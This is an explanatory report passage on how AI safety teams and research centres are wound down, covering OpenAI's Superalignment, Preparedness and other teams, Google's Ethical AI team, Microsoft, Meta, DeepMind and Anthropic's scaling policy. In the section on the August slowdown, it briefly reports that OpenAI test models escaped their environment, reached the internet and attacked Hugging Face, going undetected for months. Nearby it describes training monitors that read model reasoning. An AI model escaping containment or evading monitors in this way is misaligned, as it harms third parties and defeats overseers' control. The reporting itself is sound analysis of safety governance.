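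The host is the only factor that cleanly separates the two centres that closed from the other three, since both closures happened in the same Oxford faculty. That could reflect how Oxford manages such centres, or it could be a coincidence, because with only five cases some difference was almost bound to line up with the outcome. Such closures also happen outside Oxford and outside AI research. In February 2026 University College London announced that it would disband its interdisciplinary Institute of Advanced Studies that July because it was not financially sustainable, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies* (2026).

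### How a centre can end without a decision

University College London made a decision and gave a reason for it, but a centre that employs its researchers on fixed-term grants can close without a decision, a stated reason or a hiring freeze like the one at Oxford. Every post needs new money and a new contract when its term ends, so the centre stays open only if people keep deciding to renew them.

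Suppose a centre has 20 researchers on three-year grants, and each grant has an 80 per cent chance of renewal. If it wins no new grants, it can expect to have 16 researchers after three years, about 13 after six and 10 after nine. With one-year grants and the same chance of renewal, it can expect to have 10 after three years, because each grant has to be renewed three times instead of once. These odds are invented, and generous by the standards of competitive research funding, but they show why the length of a grant matters even when its size does not change.

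The real decline would probably be faster, because each loss makes others more likely. Researchers start looking for their next job well before the money runs out, and those with the best prospects tend to leave first. They are often the people who would have written the next grant application. Their colleagues then spend more time on fundraising and less on the research that might attract funders. Fewer grants are left to cover the cost of an administrator, and eventually the department has to ask whether a centre with three people needs one.

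A centre whose staff are on fixed-term contracts can close without anyone wanting it to. A foundation might turn down an application, perhaps for good reasons, a researcher might accept a permanent job elsewhere, and a head of department with a tight budget might decline to cover six months' salary. If the staff were permanent, the university would have to propose redundancies and defend them, which would give the centre's supporters a specific proposal to oppose and a deadline for opposing it. Without that process, the first public sign of trouble may be a closing notice.

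Staff at these centres understand this, which is why CSER wanted an endowed chair and CSET started looking for new donors before its main grant ended. An endowment keeps a centre from shrinking to nothing, but it protects only the posts it covers. If every other grant at CSER lapsed, Cambridge would still have a professor of global risk, who would have to rebuild the centre or work alone.

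## OpenAI's safety teams, 2023–2026

OpenAI had plenty of money when it broke up its safety teams. It dissolved three between May 2024 and February 2026, and the Financial Times reported that it dissolved a fourth in July 2026, which OpenAI denies. The company absorbed these teams into other groups and did not dismiss the staff of any of them when it reorganised them. Usually the leader resigned or took another post and everyone else moved.

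Two of the teams dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people.

| Team | Task | Size | Dates | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Finding ways to control AI far more capable than people | About 25 at the end | July 2023 to May 2024 | Both leaders resigned and OpenAI reassigned the rest |
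| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | No public figure | Until October 2024 | The leader resigned and OpenAI divided the staff among other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's stated mission, that AGI should benefit everyone | 7 at the end | September 2024 to February 2026 | The leader got a new title and the staff moved |
| Preparedness | Measuring and limiting catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models | No public figure | From late 2023 | Disputed |

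### A charity that needed investors

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Musk put in $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that he left in 2018 after failing to win over its other leaders. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the charity's mission in order to enrich insiders.

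Several people from OpenAI's early years testified at the trial, held in Oakland in spring 2026. One was Joshua Achiam, who later led the Mission Alignment team. He described a tense staff meeting in February 2018 at which Musk, a major donor who was leaving, told 50 to 60 employees that his company Tesla would soon compete with OpenAI for engineers. Achiam considered this a conflict of interest, The American Bazaar (2026) reported.

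Musk seems to have kept donating to OpenAI after he left. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* puts his last contribution four years before the lawsuit, or about 2020. His departure probably mattered less than the cost of computing, which donations the size of his could not have covered for long. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in a single funding round in 2024, more than 170 times what Musk had given in those first years. Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He had an obvious interest in saying so. The court never ruled on whether he and Brockman had broken their promises, because the jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims.

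In 2019 OpenAI created its for-profit arm, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit, in which investors could earn a return up to a fixed limit. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who later led AGI Readiness, wrote at the time that the plan had worried him because OpenAI's nonprofit status was part of what had attracted him. He came to accept it partly because so many colleagues had raised the same concern, and he thought the outcome was "ultimately" a matter of culture. A freelance journalist who covers AI companies quotes this in the Obsolete Newsletter and counts how many of Brundage's colleagues stayed. Of the 29 OpenAI authors listed on four papers Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020, only five were still at the company by October 2024.

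In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter demanding his return. He was reinstated, and several of the board members who had voted against him stepped down. The nonprofit still formally controlled the company, but its board had failed to enforce its strongest power, so safety staff could hardly rely on it in smaller disputes. Meanwhile, investors were gaining influence. The 2024 funding round was reportedly conditional on OpenAI becoming a for-profit public benefit corporation.

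### Superalignment and the missing computing power

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it warned that AI smarter than all humans combined could try to kill or enslave people, and admitted that it had no way to control such a system. The team's goal was to find one within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a longtime researcher, led it. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", meaning processing power, mostly on the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

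The Superalignment team never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it, according to six people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. The team's chips came out of the company's ordinary budget, which leaders reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, but OpenAI routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, but others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI answered Kahn's questions.

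OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20 per cent. One source said it could have meant a fifth of the July 2023 total in each of the four years, or 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in the ten months it existed, so the shortfall by itself doesn't prove a broken promise. The refused requests are stronger evidence, since the team was far below the promised total on any reading when it asked for chips. OpenAI then made the promise impossible to keep, at least to this team, by dissolving it with more than three years left to run. The promised compute had also been shrinking as a share of OpenAI's total, because it was based on what the company had secured by July 2023 and OpenAI kept acquiring more.

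The sources disagree about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after the fight over Altman. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and had delivered the news, then said he regretted it, and he never returned to work. He had been the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments about compute. A sixth source said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be true, but if the sixth source is right, the team lacked compute even with a co-founder in charge.

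Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Goldman (2024) described this as folding the team into broader research. The team had published at least one substantial result, in December 2023, on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. Kahn's sources said that its more ambitious ideas had stalled for lack of chips.

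All of these sources except Leike were anonymous, partly because of OpenAI's contracts. Employees who left had to sign an agreement under which the company could take back their vested shares if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that he was having it changed. Until then, a former employee's silence was poor evidence that they were content with the company. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the staff who worked on AGI safety had left by August 2024.

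### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The next team OpenAI disbanded, AGI Readiness, needed fewer chips because it gave advice and did not run large experiments. Rosie Campbell, a former member called as a witness by Musk's lawyers, testified that the team considered the risks of AGI and how to mitigate them. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), it was especially worried about a few companies gaining disproportionate power. OpenAI was therefore paying the team to study a danger that OpenAI might pose.

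Brundage announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that the team would break up. Its economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, and the others joined various teams. Of the several reasons he gave for leaving, the most relevant to OpenAI's role as a host was its limits on publishing. He thought it reasonable for a company to review what its researchers publish, and had helped to write OpenAI's rules, but "for me the constraints have become too much". He also felt that he had already told the executives and the board most of what he had to tell them. In the same announcement he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and he didn't think the company's leaders would disagree.

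He left on friendly terms. OpenAI offered to support his independent work, and he called the company an exciting place to do many kinds of work. The Obsolete Newsletter suggests that he may have held back to avoid scaring other safety-minded people away from OpenAI. This is possible, but it rests on a close reading of his farewell. An adviser's influence depends on whether executives take the advice and whether the adviser can publish it if they don't, and OpenAI controlled both.

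Some of the team's projects passed to Mission Alignment, which Achiam was then building. Altman had announced that team on 25 September 2024, the day Murati and two senior researchers said they were leaving. Mission Alignment lasted about sixteen months. In early 2026 OpenAI moved the team's seven members to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist", as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed. By August he too had left. Nobody has described a quarrel over this team or a shortage of resources. With seven people and a mandate as broad as the company's mission, it may have had no task that another team needed it to finish.

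### The dispute over Preparedness

Preparedness had a much more definite job. It tested whether OpenAI's models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and whether they could be dangerously persuasive or autonomous. It followed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, which sets the capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

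The Preparedness team has lost three heads since July 2024. The first, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, moved to research on AI reasoning that month, days before a group of senators wrote to Altman about safety. OpenAI did not announce the move. Obsolete, the same journalist's newsletter, quotes a former senior employee as saying that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 and announced on LinkedIn that he was now "an intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare, after eleven years away from coding. He seems to have been pleased with the change, and OpenAI said he had helped prepare the next version of the framework. In February 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from its rival Anthropic to run Preparedness. He held the post for about five months and now studies the implications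 of AI that improves itself.

When Candela left, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness work was already spread across several teams. Sixteen months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team and spread its work across several teams. OpenAI may have rebuilt a central group in between, since it hired someone to lead one, or the team may have been a loose arrangement for most of that time. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that a single self-contained team existed until July 2026.

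In early July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that all the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, left, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Stan noted that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. The reported end of Preparedness followed about three weeks later.

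In its denial of 18 August, OpenAI said that the people now in charge of the separate risks all report to Jain, so one person should see every risk. But Jain's job covers all of safety, and OpenAI did not name a head of Preparedness in the statement. Brockman defended the restructuring as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to a Financial Times quote repeated in CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. His defence and the denial are compatible if the team still exists in name but its work has moved.

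Nothing made public since then seems to have settled the matter. In August and September, OpenAI published three long posts about Astra, the model whose hacking ability had alarmed the company. The posts repeatedly mention the Preparedness Framework but never a Preparedness team, though one describes duties for the "safety, security, and research teams". This is weak evidence, but it fits the Financial Times' account somewhat better than OpenAI's.

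### How a company takes a safety team apart

Ordinary management decisions at OpenAI were enough to bring about these endings, starting with the budget. Superalignment had no money or chips of its own, so OpenAI would have had to renew its four-year commitment in sixteen quarterly budgets. In each one, the team had to compete with products that customers were waiting for, while its own results might matter only years later, if at all.

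The executives who made those decisions were also responsible for releasing the next model. Every chip they gave to Superalignment was one they could not use for training, so they could refuse a request without being hostile to safety work. The same pressure affected the testing of finished models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, a description the company called unfair. That month OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier.

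A team that is losing these contests depends on a leader who can appeal to senior leadership, and the company can move that leader. Sutskever lost his influence in a fight about something else, and Mądry was reassigned. The company may have good reasons for such moves, but it doesn't have to give them. Once the leader has gone, the company can easily dissolve the team. Its members keep their pay and join groups that want them, so there are no layoffs to contest and often no announcement.

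Power over releases might have protected the teams, but OpenAI does not appear to have given any of them a veto. It gave the formal decisions to committees instead. The Safety and Security Committee, created in May 2024, makes recommendations to the full board on critical decisions. Five senior employees sat on it at the start, and by April 2025 only two of them still had similar jobs at OpenAI. Altman left the committee in September 2024, which made it more independent of management. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, decides which safeguards a model needs. Its leadership rotates every year, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotation makes it harder to remove a troublesome chair without anyone noticing, but it also gives each chair little time to build the standing that Sutskever once had. The framework published in April 2025 did not name the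 group's members.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published in 2024 soon after Superalignment ended, describes a similar cycle at other technology companies. Executives lose enthusiasm for a safety team and gradually defund it, and some of its idealists go public. The company then dissolves the team in a reorganisation and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Superalignment fits this pattern closely, except that its leaders went public only as it ended. The two smaller teams fit less well, since nobody has reported that OpenAI deprived either of resources, and Brundage's criticism was mild. The account is most useful on the final step, because a company would make the same announcement whether it believed in spreading safety work across its teams or wanted to get rid of a nuisance.

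### What the August slowdown tests

OpenAI has argued for integrating safety work with model development since the week Superalignment ended. Altman and Brockman wrote that week that they wanted a "very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities", with more testing of models under development and less theory about future ones. If they were right, safety staff who work alongside the engineers should find it easier to stop something dangerous. The first public evidence on this after the reorganisation came from Astra.

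Late on 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced a pause in all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns. OpenAI informed the White House voluntarily.

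OpenAI also paused training more widely, for a different reason. Other OpenAI models had earlier escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that for two weeks the company then stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September the company declared Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release, at first reserving the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

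This is real evidence for integration. The company accepted delays in the middle of a race with Anthropic and ahead of a stock market listing that could value it at around $1 trillion. Its new rules also give safety staff a share of the power to stop work. If the monitoring system flags a serious breach during training or testing, it alerts the safety, security and research teams together. All three are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

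Computing power for monitoring also comes with each run that needs it, so no team has to ask for it every quarter. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the model activity it watches. That matches the percentage promised to Superalignment, but it applies only to monitored activity and is used to monitor today's models, whereas Superalignment was meant to study future ones. The method has roots in OpenAI's own alignment research, which continued after the teams ended. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released tests of how well a model's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour, and its co-authors include Glaese and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Four months later OpenAI was using monitors to read such reasoning whenever Astra worked as an agent.

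The earlier arrangement had not worked especially well either. According to TNW, the escaped models operated for months before anyone caught them, and OpenAI says it had a Preparedness team during that period. Monitoring at the time did not cover every training run in which a model used tools. The team may not have been responsible for containing test models, but having one did not prevent the kind of accident it was supposed to anticipate.

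Still, the slowdown is a weak test of the new structure. It came about a week after the reported break-up, so the people who tested Astra had presumably been doing the same work in July. They were applying a framework from 2023. The slowdown also came just after an embarrassing accident, while members of Congress were demanding answers and a British regulator was watching. Almost any company would have been careful then, however it organized its safety staff.

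OpenAI still did not name who decided to clear the model for release, and all three posts use "we". Glaese explained the Critical rating to reporters in a briefing that Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) covered. An executive in charge of both research and safety can presumably halt a training run, which Leike could not do. But if that executive decides a risk is worth taking, people outside the executive's office may never hear of the disagreement. With a separate safety team, someone else would at least have lost the argument and might resign and explain why, as Leike did.

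So far, the slowdown shows only that OpenAI can still stop when its leaders agree that it should. A harder test would come if safety staff wanted to hold back a model in an ordinary month and the executives responsible for the launch did not. No such case has become public since the reorganisation.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Without a separate team to represent them, safety staff have to raise objections as individuals. Brundage's farewell message had urged colleagues to do so, saying that people nearly always overestimate the consequences of raising a concern. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an outside research group that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

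OpenAI says an investigation found that the fired employees had broken clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the attack. Korbak says the company told him, verbally but not in writing, that it had fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting work and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

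Outsiders can't tell from this whether the dismissals were fair. Company records should confirm or refute the request Wang describes, and OpenAI could have good reasons for not discussing personnel files. The three also deny leaking to The Information, a news site, concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra. In a joint letter, they wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture" of the company and that colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever OpenAI's motives, employees who don't know why the three were dismissed can't be sure of avoiding dismissal themselves, so their safest course is to say less, especially to outsiders.

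The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. Forlini reported that the three urged OpenAI to keep its commitment to embed such auditors in the company.

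## Safety teams at Microsoft, Meta, Google and Anthropic

Other technology companies took apart teams they had hired to find fault with their AI before OpenAI did. Google pushed out the two leaders of its Ethical AI team in the winter of 2020–2021, and in 2023 Microsoft and Meta each broke up a team with a similar job.

These older teams mostly studied harms AI was already causing, such as bias against women and black people, while OpenAI's Superalignment and Preparedness teams worked on catastrophes that have not happened. People on both sides take this difference seriously. Timnit Gebru, who later co-led the Google team, once wrote that she was not worried about machines taking over the world but about the narrowness of the people building AI. The older teams are still a fair comparison because their companies had the same powers over them as OpenAI had over its teams, and were also in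 a hurry to ship products.

### Google's Ethical AI team, 2017–2021

Margaret Mitchell started Google's Ethical AI team in late 2017, and Timnit Gebru joined as co-leader in September 2018. The team had about a dozen members, including sociologists and anthropologists, and belonged to Google Brain, then the company's best-known AI laboratory.

*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes how Google's Ethical AI team relied on persuasion. When members noticed that Gmail's suggested replies treated engineers as men by default, one of them spoke privately to an engineer on the product, and Google eventually changed the feature. The team also helped convince Google to limit its face recognition service to public figures and vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon were selling theirs for almost any use. Product teams that wanted safeguards often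 had no engineers available to build them, so Mitchell sometimes wrote the code herself.

Gebru, Mitchell, three colleagues and two outside academics wrote a paper surveying the known problems of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google was already using these models in its search engine. The paper passed internal review and was submitted to a conference. In November 2020 an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru offered to remove her own name if Google explained who had reviewed the paper and made future reviews more open. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team was stable. She also sent a list of colleagues an angry email about the company's diversity programmes. Google ended her employment the next day and has always called it a resignation.

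Jeff Dean, the head of research, said the paper was below Google's standard, partly because one section overlooked newer work on energy use. The conference accepted it anyway. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why. One employee said that resistance to research grew as it came closer to search and advertising. Others suspected that rival teams resented the intrusion, and Gebru had clashed with managers over diversity for two years. These explanations are compatible, since a manager who wanted to protect a product and one who was tired of a difficult employee could both have supported stopping the paper.

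Mitchell then used a script to search her work email for notes on discrimination, according to Simonite's sources. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying she had broken its security policies and taken confidential documents. VentureBeat reported that shortly before the investigation began, she had emailed the company to condemn its treatment of Gebru.

Google kept the rest of the team, and most of the staff stayed, but the team lost its independence. Google put it and its other "responsible AI" groups under an engineering executive, Marian Croak, and told its researchers that work on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Fortune (2021) reported that Samy Bengio, the manager both leaders had considered an ally, lost part of his job in the reorganisation and announced his resignation in April. He went to Apple, and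 Gebru began raising money for an independent institute.

### Microsoft and Meta, 2022–2023

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers at its peak in 2020. It showed product designers how to apply the company principles written by a separate group, the Office of Responsible AI. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* describes one of the team's last projects, a memo on Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures using OpenAI's technology. The team, which could only advise, warned that the tool could imitate an artist's style almost perfectly and proposed blocking the names of living artists. Employees say Microsoft launched the tool in several countries without blocking those names. Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

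In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of the team elsewhere in the company, leaving about seven people. John Montgomery, a vice president, told them in a recorded meeting that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers very fast. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he didn't think he would, because the pressure had not changed. He said the team was "evolving" and that more of its work would now happen inside product teams. Five months later, Microsoft eliminated what was left of the team as part of 10,000 layoffs. OpenAI's leaders made a similar argument for integration in 2024 to defend the end of Superalignment.

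According to Platformer, Microsoft had told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. A memo about illustrators could hardly outweigh that revenue, even though it sensibly presented the problem as a risk to Microsoft's brand.

In June 2022, Meta broke up its central AI division. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said the division's structure had made it hard to turn research into marketable products. Meta (2022) acknowledged that a central organisation had given its AI staff leverage in some areas, but said it had also made it difficult to work closely with product groups. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* reports that the Responsible AI team, which worked on reducing bias in the company's models, moved to a department that builds tools for nonprofits. Three months later, Meta closed a separate Responsible Innovation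 team, which one of its vice presidents had praised a year earlier, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022).

In November 2023 Meta split up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the generative AI team and some to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023), citing a report by The Information. They were to keep supporting responsible AI work across the company. Much less is known about this team than about the other two, including whether it ever tried to stop a release.

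| Team | Power over products | What set off the change | Where people went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ethical AI | Persuasion | A dispute over a critical paper | Google removed both leaders; the others stayed under a new executive |
| Microsoft ethics and society | Advice to designers | Pressure to ship OpenAI's models | Most moved to other teams in 2022; Microsoft laid off the last seven or so in 2023 |
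| Meta Responsible AI | No known veto | A shift of resources to generative AI | Generative AI and AI infrastructure |

OpenAI therefore looks typical, at least in its methods. Moving people into product groups was already common when OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, and the new generation of AI models played a part in all three earlier cases. But these are the teams that made the news. Microsoft still had three groups working on AI risks after the layoffs, and Google said it had hundreds of people working on responsible AI when it dismissed Mitchell.

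The type of harm a team studies probably affects when it gets into trouble. Staff who look for bias or copied artwork find faults in current products, so they can soon annoy the people selling them, but they can also point to lawsuits and bad publicity that the company would like to avoid. Staff who study catastrophic risk may work for years without delaying anything. The company can therefore easily tolerate them, but it can also easily deny them resources, as happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team. If a model then reaches a dangerous threshold, these staff may need to hold up the company's most valuable asset.

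### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

The founders of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, sought contractual protection before the sale. 9to5Google, citing the magazine 1843, reports that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before. The agreement was meant to prevent Google from taking control of DeepMind's technology unilaterally, and it gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence the laboratory built. The companies did not reveal who sat on the board. On paper, this was a far stronger right than any OpenAI safety team is known to have had, but it applied to a technology that had not been built.

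DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google over a new legal structure. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the options included a partial spin-out and a legal form that nonprofit groups use. According to The Verge Today's account of the same investigation, the founders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google called off the talks in April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

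The founders had little to bargain with because Google owned the laboratory, covered its large losses and supplied its computers. They could have resigned, but Google would have kept their technology.

Google has drawn DeepMind closer since then. In 2023 it merged the laboratory with Google Brain to compete with ChatGPT. In August 2026 DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis became chairman and gave up the title of chief executive, which nobody else took. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily operations, works in California and reports directly to Google's chief executive. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), engineers said the laboratory was losing its separate identity. Google disputes this and says DeepMind will keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

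DeepMind has kept people working on catastrophic risk throughout. Its researchers were publishing technical papers on AI safety by 2017, four years before Anthropic was founded, and it still had a dedicated safety team in 2026, which is a long run for a corporate group. Nolan reports delayed models and burnt-out staff at the laboratory but mentions no cuts to the safety team. That team is separate from the responsibility team, which Google was moving out of DeepMind in August 2026.

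The safety researchers have had less success influencing what Google does with its models. In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, the company pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped that pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on the safety team, argued against the deal inside the company for months and tried to recruit Dean as an ally. He resigned in June. More than 580 employees signed a letter of protest, and some of DeepMind's London staff began a drive to unionise. Google has declined to recognise the union voluntarily.

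A safety team would not normally have a veto over a military contract, so the episode is little evidence of whether DeepMind's team could stop a dangerous model. But it does suggest that legal independence does not explain why the team has lasted. Google refused to grant that independence in 2021, and the team has continued for at least five years since.

### Anthropic's structure and its safety policy

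Safety work should be easiest to sustain at Anthropic, because former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 to work on AI safety. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. These arrangements allow the company to put safety ahead of profit but don't require it to do so in any particular case.

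Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough to, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. It would need those safeguards before going further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The policy made safety staff's work a condition of the next launch, which gave them power that OpenAI's teams lacked. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, which it had running by May 2025.

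Anthropic had been adjusting the policy from early on. After the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level of danger before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee who steals a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that a few employees capable of theft would add little to it. The argument is reasonable, but the timing invites the suspicion that Anthropic lowered the standard in order to meet it.

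Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to hold back regardless of what its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises delays in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it has a strong safety case, but only while it believes its lead is significant. If all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race against even one competitor without strong safeguards, which is when delaying would hurt the company most. Anthropic says it would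 still strongly consider pausing in that case.

Anthropic gives several reasons for changing its policy. If it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Its tests were also ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. That weakened its case for asking other companies or governments to act, and the US government had lost interest in regulation. Stronger models might also need safeguards that no single company could provide. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible. Anthropic could have kept the old wording and defined the higher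 levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the policy's spirit. In a statement that Firstpost quotes, it also cited "heightened competition".

Critics accept much of this description but object to Anthropic's response. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety pledges worthless. In a follow-up, Mowshowitz writes that people had relied on these promises when making important decisions. Other critics add that if the commitment had always depended on competitors, Anthropic could have said so in 2023. Anthropic answers that it always called the policy a "living document". That defense justifies changes to the details better than the removal of the central promise, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's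 RSP v3.0*, describe as a commitment to pause.

Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The burden of its safeguards had been reasonable so far, and it withdrew the promise before keeping it became difficult. Withdrawing it early was more candid than breaking it in the middle of a race. But nobody will now find out whether Anthropic would have kept the original promise, and safety staff have lost their strongest argument for stopping a launch.

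Anthropic's safety teams have gained some procedural protection. The company must publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and a designated officer approves decisions to train or release them. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and to reject the reviewers Anthropic proposes. Anthropic has also given METR's staff access similar to an employee's. Departing employees may raise safety concerns in public regardless of any other agreement they sign, whereas OpenAI once threatened to take shares from former employees who criticized it. But the officer works for Anthropic, and the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the safety policy. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance could read the full risk reports. Anthropic then reduced this to a minimum of 200 staff, saying that some of the material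 was too sensitive to circulate in a growing company.

Anthropic has also shown that it will accept a major setback to uphold a principle. It refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance for the Pentagon, which then declared it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Nolan reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others signed deals for classified use.

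### Why some corporate teams last

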